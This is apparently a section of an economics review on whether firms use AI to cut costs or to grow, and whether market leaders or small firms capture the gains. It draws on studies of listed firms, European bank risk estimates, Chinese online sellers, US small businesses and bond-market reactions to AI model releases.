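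They also used the university ties from Babina and colleagues' study as an instrument. The estimate for patents has the expected sign, but taken literally it means that adopting AI multiplies a firm's patents by more than 450. That regression compares different firms instead of following the same firm over time, so the ties probably reflect lasting differences between firms, such as research-heavy companies recruiting at research universities. Babina and colleagues' use of the instrument is less open to this objection because they studied changes over eight years.

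Acharya and colleagues found no significant change in operating costs and concluded that AI works through innovation rather than cost cutting. Their cost figures are too noisy to rule out cost cutting. Three years after adoption, the estimated change in production costs has a standard error of about 12% of sales. Costs could fall by 10% of sales, enough to double many companies' profits, without the test detecting it. The headcount estimate is much more precise and makes large staff cuts unlikely.

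The two studies also differ on productivity. Babina and colleagues found that staff grew faster but productivity did not, and Acharya and colleagues found the reverse. Part of the reason may be that hiring an AI specialist adds an employee, whereas installing a program does not. The studies also use different samples and measures of productivity. Both nevertheless link AI to more innovation, and neither finds that the firms shrank.

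### Innovation culture

Work by Babina and colleagues gives some evidence against the idea that innovative firms are simply the ones that choose AI. A firm's size and cash in 2010 predicted its later AI hiring, but its research spending relative to sales did not, and neither did its Tobin's q after accounting for other characteristics. But research budgets and patents don't capture everything that makes a firm innovative.

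Economists use the term innovation culture for the shared values and habits that encourage employees to suggest new ideas, try them and carry on after failures. Firms with equal research budgets can have very different innovation cultures. Researchers can't observe culture directly, so they infer it from language or ask people about it.

*Measuring Corporate Culture Using Machine Learning* (Li, Mai, Shen and Yan, 2021) scores firms on five values, including innovation, by how often their managers use related words in earnings calls. Li and colleagues started with a few words for each value, and an algorithm found others that managers use in similar contexts. The innovation score captured more than research spending and patents do, and firms with stronger cultures tended to have higher valuations. *Creative Corporate Culture and Innovation* (Fiordelisi, Renneboog and colleagues, 2019) linked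 creative culture to innovation. Graham, Grennan and co-authors instead surveyed executives at more than 1,300 North American firms, and about nine in ten said that a better culture would raise their firm's value.

Both methods have weaknesses. Managers know that investors like to hear about innovation, and executives have an incentive to believe that the culture they shape is valuable. Success may also produce the culture, since a profitable firm can afford failed experiments.

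Hardly any research tests innovation culture, generative AI and share prices together. The study of AI "readiness" by Yin and co-authors and the work on labour unions come close, but the first measures strategy and investment, and the second looks at how involved and secure employees feel. A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could score firms' cultures from documents written before November 2022 and check whether exposed firms with innovative cultures gained more after ChatGPT's release, as Eisfeldt and colleagues did for firms with useful data. The comparison would need to be within industries, because technology companies talk about innovation more than most.

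### Why firms say they use AI

In the ECB's survey of euro-area firms, Ferrando and colleagues found that most firms adopted AI mainly to improve their business processes. Cutting staff costs and supporting research were secondary reasons. Improving processes can serve either cost cutting or growth, because a faster process can mean fewer staff or more output.

Lopez-Garcia and co-authors grouped the firms in the same survey by how intensively they used AI. Firms at an early stage often mentioned lower costs and greater efficiency. The 7% of firms that used AI intensively were more likely to mention research, new products and services, and employment growth. Over 84% of intensive users had invested in AI, compared with 33% of moderate users, and the intensive users planned to devote about a fifth of their total investment to it in 2026.

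Intensive users also expected faster turnover growth than non-users, and they expected to raise their prices by about 0.85 percentage points more over the following year. If they were mainly using AI to cut costs in competitive markets, we would expect their prices to rise more slowly. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that these firms may be selling better products or passing on the cost of AI. They found no evidence of job cuts among firms using AI.

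Growth may not be the only motive, however. Lopez-Garcia and co-authors estimate that when a firm thinks the share of similar firms investing in AI is 10 percentage points higher, it is 1.9 percentage points more likely to be an intensive user. The effect is strongest in information technology and professional services, and it comes mainly from established firms. A company that develops new products because its rivals do may only be defending its existing sales. Its shareholders would still be better off than if it had done nothing, but its value might not rise.

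#### Thirty interviews

*The AI Value Levers*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, draws on interviews with 30 executives about 22 uses of generative AI that they considered successful. In 91% of the cases, AI took over tasks that employees used to do. It made a process faster in 64%, improved quality in 41%, and gave the firm new products or capabilities in 36%. The categories overlap, so a project that saves labour can also help a firm grow.

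The accounting firm Aprio plans to spend $300 million on AI over five years. It says the programme frees about 20,000 more hours of staff time every four months, which it intends to use to take on more clients without hiring. If each batch of hours is saved only once, the five-year total is 300,000 hours, at a cost of $1,000 each. If each saving recurs in every later period, the total is 2.4 million hours, at $125 each. In the first case, the saved staff time could never cover the programme's cost. Even in the second, the firm needs to earn more from each hour than it pays most of its staff, which makes taking on more clients more attractive than layoffs.

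New AI features can also raise a firm's revenue without raising its share price. Adobe's executives credited generative tools in products such as Photoshop with speeding up revenue growth, but the company's shares still came under pressure in the software sell-off of early 2026.

The Belfer paper advises firms to use AI for growth and not only to save labour. This advice rests largely on earlier research, above all the study by Babina and colleagues, and not on the paper's own interviews. Those interviews didn't cover costs, savings or revenue, and the executives came from the interviewer's own professional network. The paper shows what firms are doing with generative AI, but it adds no independent evidence that using AI for growth pays better than using it to save labour.

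#### Returns that firms report

The Belfer Center paper also collects surveys of the returns companies say they earn from AI. The surveys come from the consulting firms McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and Deloitte, the Wharton business school working with a marketing consultancy, and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

| Survey | Kind of AI | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
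| MIT, 2025 | Generative | 95% of investing firms had no return |
| BCG, September 2025 | All | 40% had material value, few of them substantial value |
| Wharton, October 2025 | Generative | 74% had a positive return, 35% a significantly positive one |
| McKinsey, November 2025 | All | 39% saw some effect on operating profit, mostly under 5% of it |
| Deloitte, January 2026 | All | 40% had cut costs, 20% had raised revenue |

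The MIT and Wharton surveys both covered generative AI in the same year, but the shares of firms they found with a positive return differ by a factor of about 15. Firms' actual results can't have differed that much, so the gap must come mostly from whom the researchers asked and what they counted as a return. One of the Wharton researchers said the figures reflect the "vibe" and are closer to a perception than a financial measure.

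Cost savings are more common than extra revenue in both the Deloitte and McKinsey surveys. This is consistent with firms mainly using AI to save money, but savings are also easier to notice. A manager can count the hours a chatbot saves, whereas a new product's sales also depend on marketing, prices and competitors. The surveys also count firms without accounting for the size of their gains. If 40 firms each save 1% of their costs and 20 firms each raise profits by half through growth, most of the money comes from growth even though more firms gained by saving.

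Headcount figures are just as hard to interpret. In McKinsey's survey, 12% to 22% of respondents, depending on the department, said AI had led them to cut staff there, while 5% to 15% had added staff. Some firms also cut staff before AI has saved them any money. When the payments company Block laid off 4,000 people in February 2026, nearly half its workforce, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, presented the decision as a way to get ahead of changes that AI would bring. Such an announcement reflects what a manager expects, and investors may reward it before anyone knows whether AI can do the work.

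### Savings after ChatGPT, growth before it

Share-price evidence that Eisfeldt and colleagues gathered after ChatGPT's release points to savings on staff as the main source of gains from AI, whereas the studies of the 2010s and most of the surveys point to growth. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different technologies and outcomes.

The AI of the 2010s mostly made predictions, such as which customers would buy or which molecule might work. Better predictions help firms develop products. A chatbot writes text and code, which is what many office workers are paid to do. This difference is a reason to doubt that the earlier pattern applies to generative AI, although the Belfer paper finds no reason to. The paper's own finding that 91% of the projects saved labour is another reason.

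There is some evidence that firms also use generative AI to develop products. According to the Belfer paper, a March 2026 Atlanta Fed report found that firms using generative AI tended to raise their revenue per worker by innovating and expanding into new markets, rather than by cutting costs and staff. The Belfer paper calls this similar to what Babina and colleagues found. Innovation plays a similar role in both findings, but Babina and colleagues found no rise in sales per worker. If the Atlanta Fed's result holds up, generative AI may be helping firms grow and become more productive at the same time.

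The studies measure different outcomes as well as different technologies. Share prices in December 2022 reflected what investors expected from a tool that was two weeks old, whereas Babina and colleagues measured what had happened to firms over eight years. Investors can see at once that a chatbot might do a clerk's work, but they can't price a product that nobody has thought of yet. An early share-price reaction is therefore likely to reflect savings more than growth, even if growth eventually matters more.

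Each side has good evidence for the channel it found but weak evidence against the other. The revenue estimates of Eisfeldt and colleagues are too noisy to rule out growth, and the innovation studies' cost and productivity estimates are too noisy to rule out savings.

Selection affects the growth evidence more. Firms choose how to use AI, and a firm with promising ideas will use it to develop them, while one in a declining market will use it to cut costs. The first would probably have done better anyway. Babina and colleagues' instrument addresses the decision to hire AI staff, but not the choice of what those staff work on. Advice to choose growth over savings would require comparing otherwise similar firms that used the same AI for different purposes, and no study has done this yet.

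Firms may also cut costs first and pursue growth later, which could reconcile part of the evidence. A company might begin by automating routine work, because the savings are easy to justify to its finance department, and later use the freed staff and new skills to expand. The European survey is consistent with this, since light users mention costs and intensive users mention growth. But it compared different firms at one point in time, and the intensive users include many technology companies that probably aimed at growth from the start. Following the light users of 2025 for several years would show whether their aims change as they use AI more.

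## Whether the leading firms capture the gains

Firms that invested in AI during the 2010s grew faster than others, mainly by launching new products. Industries will become more concentrated if large firms gain more from AI than small ones, but market leaders' advantage will shrink, even in industries that gain overall, if AI tools let small firms do what only large ones could afford before. Researchers have found evidence of both effects.

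### Superstar firms

Superstar firms are the few highly productive and profitable firms that hold a large share of their industry's sales. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, by Autor, Dorn and colleagues, uses them to explain why wages have shrunk as a share of national income in the United States and many other countries. When globalisation or a new technology moves sales towards the most productive firms in an industry, the industry becomes more concentrated. Those firms spend a smaller share of their revenue on wages because they earn more on each sale and spread their overheads over more sales. Labour's share of income can therefore fall even if no firm changes how much of its own revenue goes to staff.

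Suppose an industry has one superstar firm with sales of 50 and many ordinary firms with combined sales of 50. The superstar spends 40% of its sales on wages and the others spend 70%, so wages come to 20 + 35 = 55. If the superstar's sales rise to 70 and the others' fall to 30, wages come to 28 + 21 = 49. Labour's share of the industry's sales falls from 55% to 49% only because customers moved to the superstar.

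The theory predicts that labour's share will fall most in the industries where concentration rises most, that most of the fall will come from sales moving between firms, and that the same patterns will appear outside the United States. Autor and colleagues tested the theory with American census data going back to 1982 and found support for all their predictions. Their companion paper, *Concentrating on the Fall of the Labor Share*, describes this kind of competition as "winner take most".

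Sales should go to the firms that are most productive now, which are not necessarily last decade's leaders. AI could therefore make an industry more concentrated while ruining the company that currently dominates it.

### How AI could widen or narrow a leader's advantage

AI favours large firms when it has a high fixed cost. Suppose each company must build its own system, which costs $1 million a year whatever the company's size and saves 2% of sales. A company with sales of $1 billion saves $20 million, or $19 million after paying for the system. A company with sales of $10 million would save only $200,000, so it wouldn't build one. The same is true of any company with sales below $50 million, so the large company gains a cost advantage over them of almost 2% of sales.

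If a software provider instead builds the system once and rents it out for $14 a month, the yearly fee of $168 pays for itself at any company with sales above $8,400. The billion-dollar company still saves $20 million, but its small rivals also save 2% of sales, so AI no longer gives it an advantage over them.

Data can make a large firm's advantage grow. A shop with more customers has data on more purchases, so it better predicts what to stock and attracts still more customers. Large firms can also outbid small ones for AI specialists, and their cash helps them through the years when an AI project costs more than it earns.

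A cheap AI tool can also give smaller rivals some of the skill that set the leader apart. For example, a leading online shop's product descriptions might deserve 9 out of 10 and a small rival's 4. If an AI tool writes descriptions worth 7, the rival can use it to cut the gap from five points to two, while the leader gains nothing. But if the tool offers twenty drafts and the leader's staff are better at picking the best one, the leader may gain more than the rival.

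Barwick, Fang and colleagues (2026) model both effects in *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* and find that theory alone can't settle which is stronger. When everyone gets the same tools, AI partly duplicates what capable firms already have and fills larger gaps at weaker ones. But if the value a firm gets from AI rises steeply enough with its existing abilities, larger firms gain more even in proportion to their size. As an example of the second case, they cite a study by Otis and others of an AI business assistant for entrepreneurs. The assistant helped strong performers and hurt weak ones, because the two groups acted on different parts of similar advice.

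### Evidence that large firms pull ahead

Babina and colleagues found that the link between AI investment and growth was much stronger among firms that were larger at the start. They attribute this to data, which AI needs and large firms have more of. Industries that invested more in AI also became more concentrated.

Total sales and employment also rose in those industries, so AI did more than move business from one listed firm to another. But the totals include only listed companies, so AI could still have moved business to them from private firms.

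Babina and colleagues describe the link with concentration as an association, and other causes could produce it. A few retail chains, for example, might have won customers through better logistics and then spent some of the profit on AI specialists. The firm-level evidence makes this less likely to be the full explanation, since firms' sales pulled ahead only after they hired the specialists. But there are far fewer industries than firms to compare, and many things besides AI changed which companies led American industries in the 2010s.

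Among listed companies, large firms also have a head start with generative AI. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) finds that American listed firms in the top quarter by revenue were 6.9 percentage points more likely to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to organisations. Firms in the top 5% were 9.8 points more likely. Within industries the figures were 7.2 and 11.3 points, so the pattern isn't just a result of large firms clustering in industries that adopt AI more.

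However, larger adopters used ChatGPT Enterprise less per employee. This may be because large companies buy access for many departments, including some that hardly need it, while smaller ones buy it for the people who asked. If so, having a contract is a poor measure of how much a firm's work has changed. The sample also excludes start-ups and private firms, where the link between size and adoption could be quite different.

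*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* uses annual reports, in which the law forbids materially misleading statements, to separate real use from hype. In 2025, 11% of these companies had built AI deeply into their business processes and another 10% were using it to make goods or deliver services. Technology companies with more employees or a higher Tobin's q adopted more AI, but neither factor made a difference in other sectors.

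Surveys that include smaller firms show a mixed pattern. Ferrando and colleagues found that large firms in the euro area use AI more often, but so do young firms, which are mostly small. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of their firms used AI, and that use was more common among younger and more productive firms. Higher use among productive firms fits the superstar theory, in which the best firms get further ahead, though some of those firms may be new, since young firms also use AI more. In the United States, the SBA Office of Advocacy reports in *AI in Business* that large firms adopted AI faster at first but that small firms have recently closed the gap.

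These figures measure AI use rather than profits from it. Nine in ten executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The leading firms' head start in adoption could raise their profits later, or rivals could catch up before it does.

### How banks reassessed market leaders

The most detailed evidence against the leading firms capturing the gains comes from European banks. Banks estimate each business borrower's probability of default, the chance that the borrower will fail to repay within the next year, and use it to decide whether to lend, how much and at what interest rate. These estimates also cover private firms, which have no share price.

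Buchetti and colleagues collected these estimates for unlisted companies outside finance in Germany, France, Italy and Spain from 2021 through 2024. The data come from the euro area's credit register, which records loans to firms above a €25,000 threshold. Each of the roughly 6.8 million observations is one bank's estimate for one firm in one quarter, so the data cover far fewer firms.

The study measured each industry's exposure mostly with task-based scores and combined these with a measure of public attention to AI in each country and quarter, based on Google searches and visits to Wikipedia pages about AI. Attention was flat until the third quarter of 2022 and then rose sharply. For each one-standard-deviation rise in attention, assessed default risk fell by 5% for firms in the most exposed quarter of industries relative to other firms.

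The fall was about 7% for firms that relied relatively little on labour and about 3% for those that relied on it more. Buchetti and colleagues suggest that AI mainly saves money for firms where labour is just one input, but is also a threat to firms that sell labour. An insurer would roughly fit the first group and a call-centre company the second.

Banks that specialized in a borrower's industry, with at least a tenth of their corporate loans there, cut their estimates for highly exposed firms by 11% to 16% more than other banks that lent to the same firm. Banks with long relationships with a borrower didn't differ from its other lenders. Knowing the industry seems to have mattered more than knowing the borrower, though the data can't yet show whether the specialized banks were right.

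#### Leaders lost some of their advantage

Buchetti and colleagues ranked firms by their sales in the three years before ChatGPT, within narrow markets defined by country and industry. They compared firms in the same market that borrowed from the same bank in the same quarter. The table shows how the market leader in a highly exposed industry fared relative to its smallest competitor when attention to AI rose by one standard deviation.

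| Outcome | Change for the leader | Usual level |
|---|---|---|
| Assessed default risk | about +8% | – |
| Credit drawn | −3.8% | – |
| Credit committed by banks | −2.4% | – |
| Chance that a lending relationship ends in the quarter | +1.2 points | 7.1% |
| Chance of adding a new lender | −0.6 points | 2.2% |

The assessed risk of firms in the top tenth of their market rose by about 10% in relative terms, and only after ChatGPT's release. In less exposed markets, higher-ranked firms showed the opposite pattern in both starting and ending bank relationships, which makes it less likely that banks were turning away from large borrowers everywhere.

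The 8% is a rise in leaders' default risk relative to that of the smallest firms, so it doesn't mean that banks thought leaders had become riskier. For example, if the default risk of the smallest firm in a market falls by 9%, from 3% to 2.73%, and the leader's falls by 2%, from 1% to 0.98%, both firms look safer than before. But the leader's risk has risen from 33% to 36% of the smallest firm's, an increase of about 8%, although the smallest firm is still almost three times as likely to default.

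Repayments followed the same pattern. Higher-ranked firms normally fall behind on their loans less often, but in highly exposed markets this advantage narrowed by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points, compared with a usual late-payment rate of 8.2% over the following year. The narrowing remained after accounting for the default risk that the firms' banks had already assigned, so the banks may not have raised their risk estimates for leaders enough.

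#### The three caveats

Buchetti and colleagues warn that they measured banks' opinions of firms' risk, which don't establish that AI has made firms in exposed industries safer. The repayment data match the change in ranking within markets, but the banks might have foreseen the leaders' trouble or only reacted to early signs of it. The fall in assessed risk for whole industries is too recent to check.

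The study also measured exposure by industry, so it doesn't show which borrowers used AI. A small firm could look safer because it uses chatbots well or because its bank expects it to. Nor can the study separate the banks' decisions from the borrowers'. A leading firm with plenty of cash may borrow less because it doesn't need the money, so a lower loan balance isn't necessarily a sign of weakness.

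The effect of AI is also hard to separate from that of interest rates, which the European Central Bank raised steeply from July 2022 to September 2023, while attention to AI was climbing. Comparing firms in the same market removes the effect that higher rates had on all of them, but not any stronger effect on leaders in the exposed industries, which could arise if, for example, those leaders had borrowed more to expand. The repayment data can't rule this out either, since high interest costs would make the same firms pay late.

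### Small sellers on a Chinese platform

The banks' estimates describe expectations, whereas Barwick and colleagues tracked the sales of firms that were using AI. They studied a leading Chinese e-commerce platform that added generative AI to the software its sellers use to run their shops. The platform began testing the system in March 2024. In April the system started generating titles, images and videos for product pages. In July the platform added tools for running the business, including daily performance reports, comparisons with competitors, suggested products and suppliers, and customer service.

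The platform develops the models and combines each seller's own data with platform-wide data. After a free month, sellers pay RMB 99 (about $14) a month. They don't have to hire specialists or collect data, so they avoid most of the fixed cost that keeps small firms from building AI themselves.

The platform's logs record who used the system, when and for what. The researchers matched adopters with similar sellers and compared how their sales changed between October 2023 and July 2025. The main results are for firms with yearly sales below RMB 5 million, or roughly $700,000. Adoption raised their monthly sales by 51.6%, mostly through a 47.0% rise in orders, so customers spent only slightly more per order.

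Adopters reached more customers, updated their products faster and offered better quality and service. The smallest firms gained most in proportion to their size. Gains were also largest at firms with the highest costs relative to sales before adoption, and in markets where demand was hard to predict. This fits the idea that the tool supplies skills a firm lacks, since a tiny seller, unlike a large brand, has no analyst to forecast demand.

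Raising sales by half is a very large effect for a $14 subscription. Sellers about to expand have more reason to try a new tool, so some of the gain could come from expansion they had already planned. Barwick and colleagues also used an instrument for adoption, as Babina and colleagues did for AI hiring, and these estimates confirmed the main result. However, the study measures sales, and a seller that cuts prices or buys more advertising could sell much more with little increase in profit.

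The size results also don't compare small sellers with market leaders. A firm with yearly sales of RMB 4 million is large within this group but tiny next to a national brand. The results show that the smallest firms in the group gained most, but not whether small sellers are catching up with big ones.

Existing firms sold more, and more new firms and products appeared, in product categories where buyers and sellers had found it harder to get good information. Barwick and colleagues conclude that AI enlarged these markets and that adopters didn't simply take sales from others. If so, small sellers can grow without large ones shrinking. But some of the extra spending may have come from rival platforms or ordinary shops, which the platform's records don't cover.

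### Older and younger small businesses in America

US small businesses have gained much less, and some appear to have gained nothing. JPMorganChase Institute's *Scaling up* (2026) uses de-identified bank transaction data from about 124,000 small businesses. It compares those that began paying for AI services every month with those that had tried AI but didn't use it regularly.

JPMorganChase found that small businesses that regularly used AI took in about $47,000 more in their first year of use (Lichtenberg, 2026). That is about 4% of the $1.2 million that the average regular user had made the year before. The results differ by the age of the business.

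| Age of business | Extra revenue, months 13 to 18 |
|---|---|
| Up to 3 years | 6.1% |
| 4 to 7 years | 7.3% |
| 8 years or more | No significant gain |

The oldest firms showed no statistically significant gain at any point in the 18 months. They may have gained a per cent or so, but with this many businesses, a gain as large as the younger firms' would probably have shown up.

Growing businesses are more likely than struggling ones to keep their subscriptions, so growth may be part of the reason some firms pay for AI regularly. But older firms that kept paying did not grow faster than older firms that stopped, so this selection could explain the whole pattern only if it worked differently at older firms.

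Chi Mac, a researcher at the Institute, told *Fortune* that older firms may have long-established processes that make AI harder to integrate, or may lack the staff to integrate it. Mac called this a hypothesis, since the data can't test it. Lichtenberg compares the older firms to factories that replaced their steam engine with an electric motor around 1900 and changed nothing else. Productivity rose at factories that rearranged their layout around the new power source. Older firms also have customer records that could help them use AI, but in this sample the records evidently didn't make up for the firms' established processes.

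The extra revenue also brought little extra profit. Expenses rose by about $31,000 in the first year, and margins stayed largely unchanged. The businesses put a bigger share of their card spending into software and digital marketing, so AI providers and advertising platforms probably received part of the gain.

An old firm is not necessarily a superstar firm; a 20-year-old restaurant may have only a dozen staff. The study gives some support to the idea that AI favours firms without old processes to change, but it provides almost no evidence about the largest companies.

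Even among small businesses, the larger ones are more likely to adopt AI. By December 2025, 26.1% of those with employees were paying for it, compared with 15.3% of those without. The JPMorganChase Institute found this gap regardless of revenue, so having employees seems to matter separately from how much a business takes in.

AI may also increase the number of small firms. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) compares the number of new firms in neighbouring areas of the same city before and after ChatGPT's release. Areas that rank high on its AI measure gained about eight more small firms per quarter than other areas, while the number of large new firms fell. The paper attributes this to generative AI lowering the fixed costs of starting a business and substituting for managers who are hard to find. A founder who would once have needed thirty people may now start with five, and some of these smaller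 startups may later become leading firms.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they cover different firms, kinds of AI and outcomes.

| Study | Firms | AI | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babina and colleagues | Listed, American | Mostly built by the firm's own specialists, 2010–2018 | Larger firms |
| *How Organizations Use AI* | Listed, American | Chatbot bought from OpenAI | Larger firms adopted more, but used it less per employee |
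| Buchetti and colleagues | Unlisted, four euro-area countries | Not observed, exposure of the industry only | Smaller competitors, in banks' estimates |
| Barwick and colleagues | Small online sellers in China | Supplied by the platform, from 2024 | The smallest sellers, in proportion |
| JPMorganChase Institute | Small American businesses | Bought from AI services | Businesses under eight years old |

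#### Who supplies the AI and the data

In the 2010s, firms needed their own specialists and data to use AI, which favoured large firms. The Chinese sellers got both from the platform, so their size hardly limited what they could use. Whether firms had to supply their own specialists and data may explain much of the difference between the two studies.

When a platform supplies the AI, however, it also keeps the asset that is hardest to copy. Suppose an AI tool raises a seller's monthly sales from RMB 20,000 to about RMB 30,000, and the seller earns 10% on the increase. The seller gains roughly RMB 1,000 a month for a fee of RMB 99, so the platform could charge several times as much before the seller gave up the tool. The platform may also earn more from the extra sales themselves. Small sellers could therefore catch up with larger ones while all of them become more dependent on one very large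 company, which may itself be the superstar firm.

Part of the difference also comes from how researchers measure AI. As Barwick and colleagues point out, a five-person firm that uses AI to write product listings doesn't advertise AI jobs or file patents, so measures based on job ads or patents miss it.

#### Listed and private firms

A "market leader" in the European bank data is an unlisted company in one country and one narrow industry. It might be a regional wholesaler with a few hundred staff, whereas the larger firms in the American study include national chains and global manufacturers. Even the small firms in the American study are listed, so they could easily be bigger than the European leaders.

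The results could therefore all be true. The very largest listed companies might gain because they can afford to build their own systems, and the smallest firms because they can rent good ones cheaply. Medium-sized leaders, whose advantage over local rivals came from better administration or a bigger sales team, would then lose some ground to both. This is a conjecture, since none of these studies follows firms of every size through the same period, but it would explain why the results for European banks seem to conflict with the American data.

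Investors in listed companies don't share in the gains of private ones, so the success of small private firms raises the value of a stock portfolio only if those firms buy from listed suppliers.

#### AI before and after 2022

The evidence for leading firms' growth ends in 2018. Generative AI is already trained on other people's text, code and images, so a new user needs less data to start, and large firms' earlier advantage may not carry over.

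Small firms may not keep benefiting as much from generative AI, though. A firm needs only a subscription to write product descriptions with AI, but connecting AI to its accounts, stock systems and customer files takes engineers and time, and the cost of that work doesn't shrink in proportion to the firm's size. If most of the value comes from such projects, large firms could regain the advantage they had in the 2010s. Cheaper AI programmers would make this less likely by lowering the cost of the projects.

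#### Proportional and absolute gains

A small firm can grow faster than a leader and still add far less in sales. Suppose a leader has sales of 80 and ten small rivals have sales of 2 each. AI raises the leader's sales by 10% and the rivals' by 30%. The leader now sells 88 and each rival 2.6, so the leader's market share falls from 80% to about 77%. But it gains 8 of the 14 in new sales, more than all ten rivals together.

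The leader has lost ground as measured by industry concentration, but its shareholders have probably gained if its profit margin held and investors hadn't already priced in a bigger rise in sales.

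## What share prices imply for productivity and market concentration

Bets on AI helped lift the American stock market in the three years to the end of 2025, and a few very large companies led the rise. This could mean that investors expect AI to raise productivity and those companies to dominate their industries, but that inference depends on several assumptions. A share price is the present value of expected future payouts, so higher prices should mean higher expected profits. Productivity rises if firms earn those profits by producing more from the same resources, and the whole economy benefits if listed companies are typical. If the gains go mainly to a few very large companies, their industries become more concentrated.

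Each step in this reasoning can fail. Share prices may reflect investors' enthusiasm rather than likely profits, and profits may come at the expense of workers or rivals rather than from higher productivity. Listed firms may not be typical of the whole economy, and a company can make up a large share of the stock market's value without having a large share of sales in any industry.

### Do investors really expect AI to change the economy?

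Two years of share returns are not enough to distinguish well-founded optimism from overpricing. Government bonds provide separate evidence, because a US Treasury bond pays the same amount however well AI companies do. An investor who is too optimistic about Nvidia has no obvious reason to buy one. If bond prices also respond to AI news, investors probably expect AI to affect the whole economy.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on long-term Treasury bonds fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks afterwards. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation.

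They then used the forecasting website Metaculus to sort the releases into good and bad news about the speed of progress. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier after 17 releases and later after 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17. Andrews and Farboodi compared these falls with yield changes around thousands of randomly drawn sets of dates. After correcting for the number of maturities tested, they found that falls this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time in a window of 15 trading days either side of a release, and 4% of the time in a window of 30 days. A test that shifted all the dates together through time gave 3% and 12%, so the evidence for a lasting fall is weaker.

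The fall in interest rates is surprising. Optimism about growth should raise rates, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. In the simplest model that Andrews and Farboodi consider, the fall could mean that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or 1.5 points if all 30 releases are added up. It could instead mean that the average release lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as human extinction or an end to scarcity, by about 0.1 percentage points.

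They find these numbers surprisingly large and discuss other explanations. AI may shift wealth towards people who own shares, while the people whose saving sets bond prices expect to have less to spend. Or the gains may go to wealthy households that save most of them, partly in bonds. In both cases, yields can fall while the economy grows faster. Growth could also make the government's debt safer, but the cost of insuring that debt against default showed no clear pattern around the releases.

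The bond evidence therefore suggests that investors take AI seriously, but it does not suggest that they expect most people to be better off. It may also overstate the total effect of AI news, because some of the changes in yields may cancel out. Björkegren (*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, 2025) found that long-term yields moved in opposite directions after releases of closed and open-weight models.

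Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's share price responded reliably to the same releases. This is weak evidence that investors expected no extra profits. In the Gordon example, a 0.1-point fall in the required return would raise the share price by 2%. The S&P 500 typically moves about 8% up or down over 60 trading days, so an average over 30 such windows has a standard error of at least 1.4 points. A 2% rise could therefore easily go undetected.

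Companies' spending is another guide to what they believe. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, estimate that justifying AI firms' current investments would take between 5 and 58 percentage points of extra cumulative GDP growth by 2030, depending on the scenario. But their calculation assumes that AI firms judge their prospects correctly. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* points out that the estimate would overstate the productivity gain if firms are building too much or racing to shut out rivals. A race of that kind can be worthwhile for the winner even if it adds little to total output.

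In *Russell's Teapot*, the economist Servaas Storm (2026) argues that the AI boom can't last, citing cash shortages at AI firms, a developing price war and trouble in private lending. Storm also expects AI's net effect on productivity to disappoint. The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 fits this view but doesn't confirm the productivity forecast. A price war would cut AI companies' profits while giving every firm that uses AI a cheaper tool, so AI shares could be overpriced even if the technology raises productivity a great deal.

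### New output, lower pay or rivals' sales

Even if investors are right about profits, a large rise in a share price usually requires only a small improvement in efficiency. In an earlier example, a firm with sales of 100 and costs of 90 became worth 18% more by cutting its costs 2%. The 18% is a one-time gain for shareholders, and the economy's gain is the 2% cut in costs.

The economy may not gain even that. Suppose firms A and B share a market, and each has sales of 100 and costs equal to 90% of sales. Each pays out its profit of 10 every year, and investors require a return of 10%, so each firm is worth 100. Firm A then uses AI to target its advertising better and takes 20 in sales from B. Customers buy no more in total, and some of B's staff move to A along with the work.

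| | Sales before | Sales after | Profit before | Profit after | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 100 | 120 | 10 | 12 | 100 | 120 |
| Firm B | 100 | 80 | 10 | 8 | 100 | 80 |
| Both | 200 | 200 | 20 | 20 | 200 | 200 |

The same number of people produce the same output, so productivity hasn't changed. But firm A's market share has risen from 50% to 60%, and a portfolio that bought A's shares and sold firm B's short would have gained 40%. Economists call A's gain at B's expense business stealing. If B is a private company, only A's gain appears in stock prices.

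Firm A's share price could also reach 120 in three other ways. The firm could cut its staff's total pay by 2 a year, which moves money from workers to owners and leaves output unchanged. It could do the same work with fewer people, which raises its own productivity but raises the country's output only if the people it no longer needs find useful work elsewhere. Or it could create a product that customers value and that takes nothing from B.

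Event studies are particularly bad at distinguishing these cases. If ChatGPT had made every American firm worth 3% more, the average abnormal return would still have been about zero, because abnormal returns exclude market-wide gains. Ranking firms within industries also removes industry-wide gains. The 5% gain on the "Artificial Minus Human" portfolio, about half of which came from losses at the least exposed firms, therefore measures a change in firms' relative value. Their total value could have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

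A gain in productivity can also lower share prices. The Kent Clark Center describes the worry in early 2026 that AI would undermine software, accounting and legal services firms. If a client replaces a costly service with a cheap AI tool that works just as well, the client saves money, the service firm's owners lose, and the resources that provided the service can be used elsewhere. If competition forces the client to pass its saving on to customers, no share price need rise.

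#### What adopters gained and other firms lost

Acharya and colleagues tried to get from individual firms to the economy. Adopters' total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital combined, rose by 8.87% relative to non-adopters. But productivity at the non-adopters fell at the same time, which Acharya and colleagues say is consistent with spillovers or competition. They add up the changes in a way associated with the economist Charles Hulten:

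aggregate change = sum over firms of [firm's weight in the economy × change in its productivity]

The result is a gain of about 0.61% in total factor productivity in a representative year after adoption.

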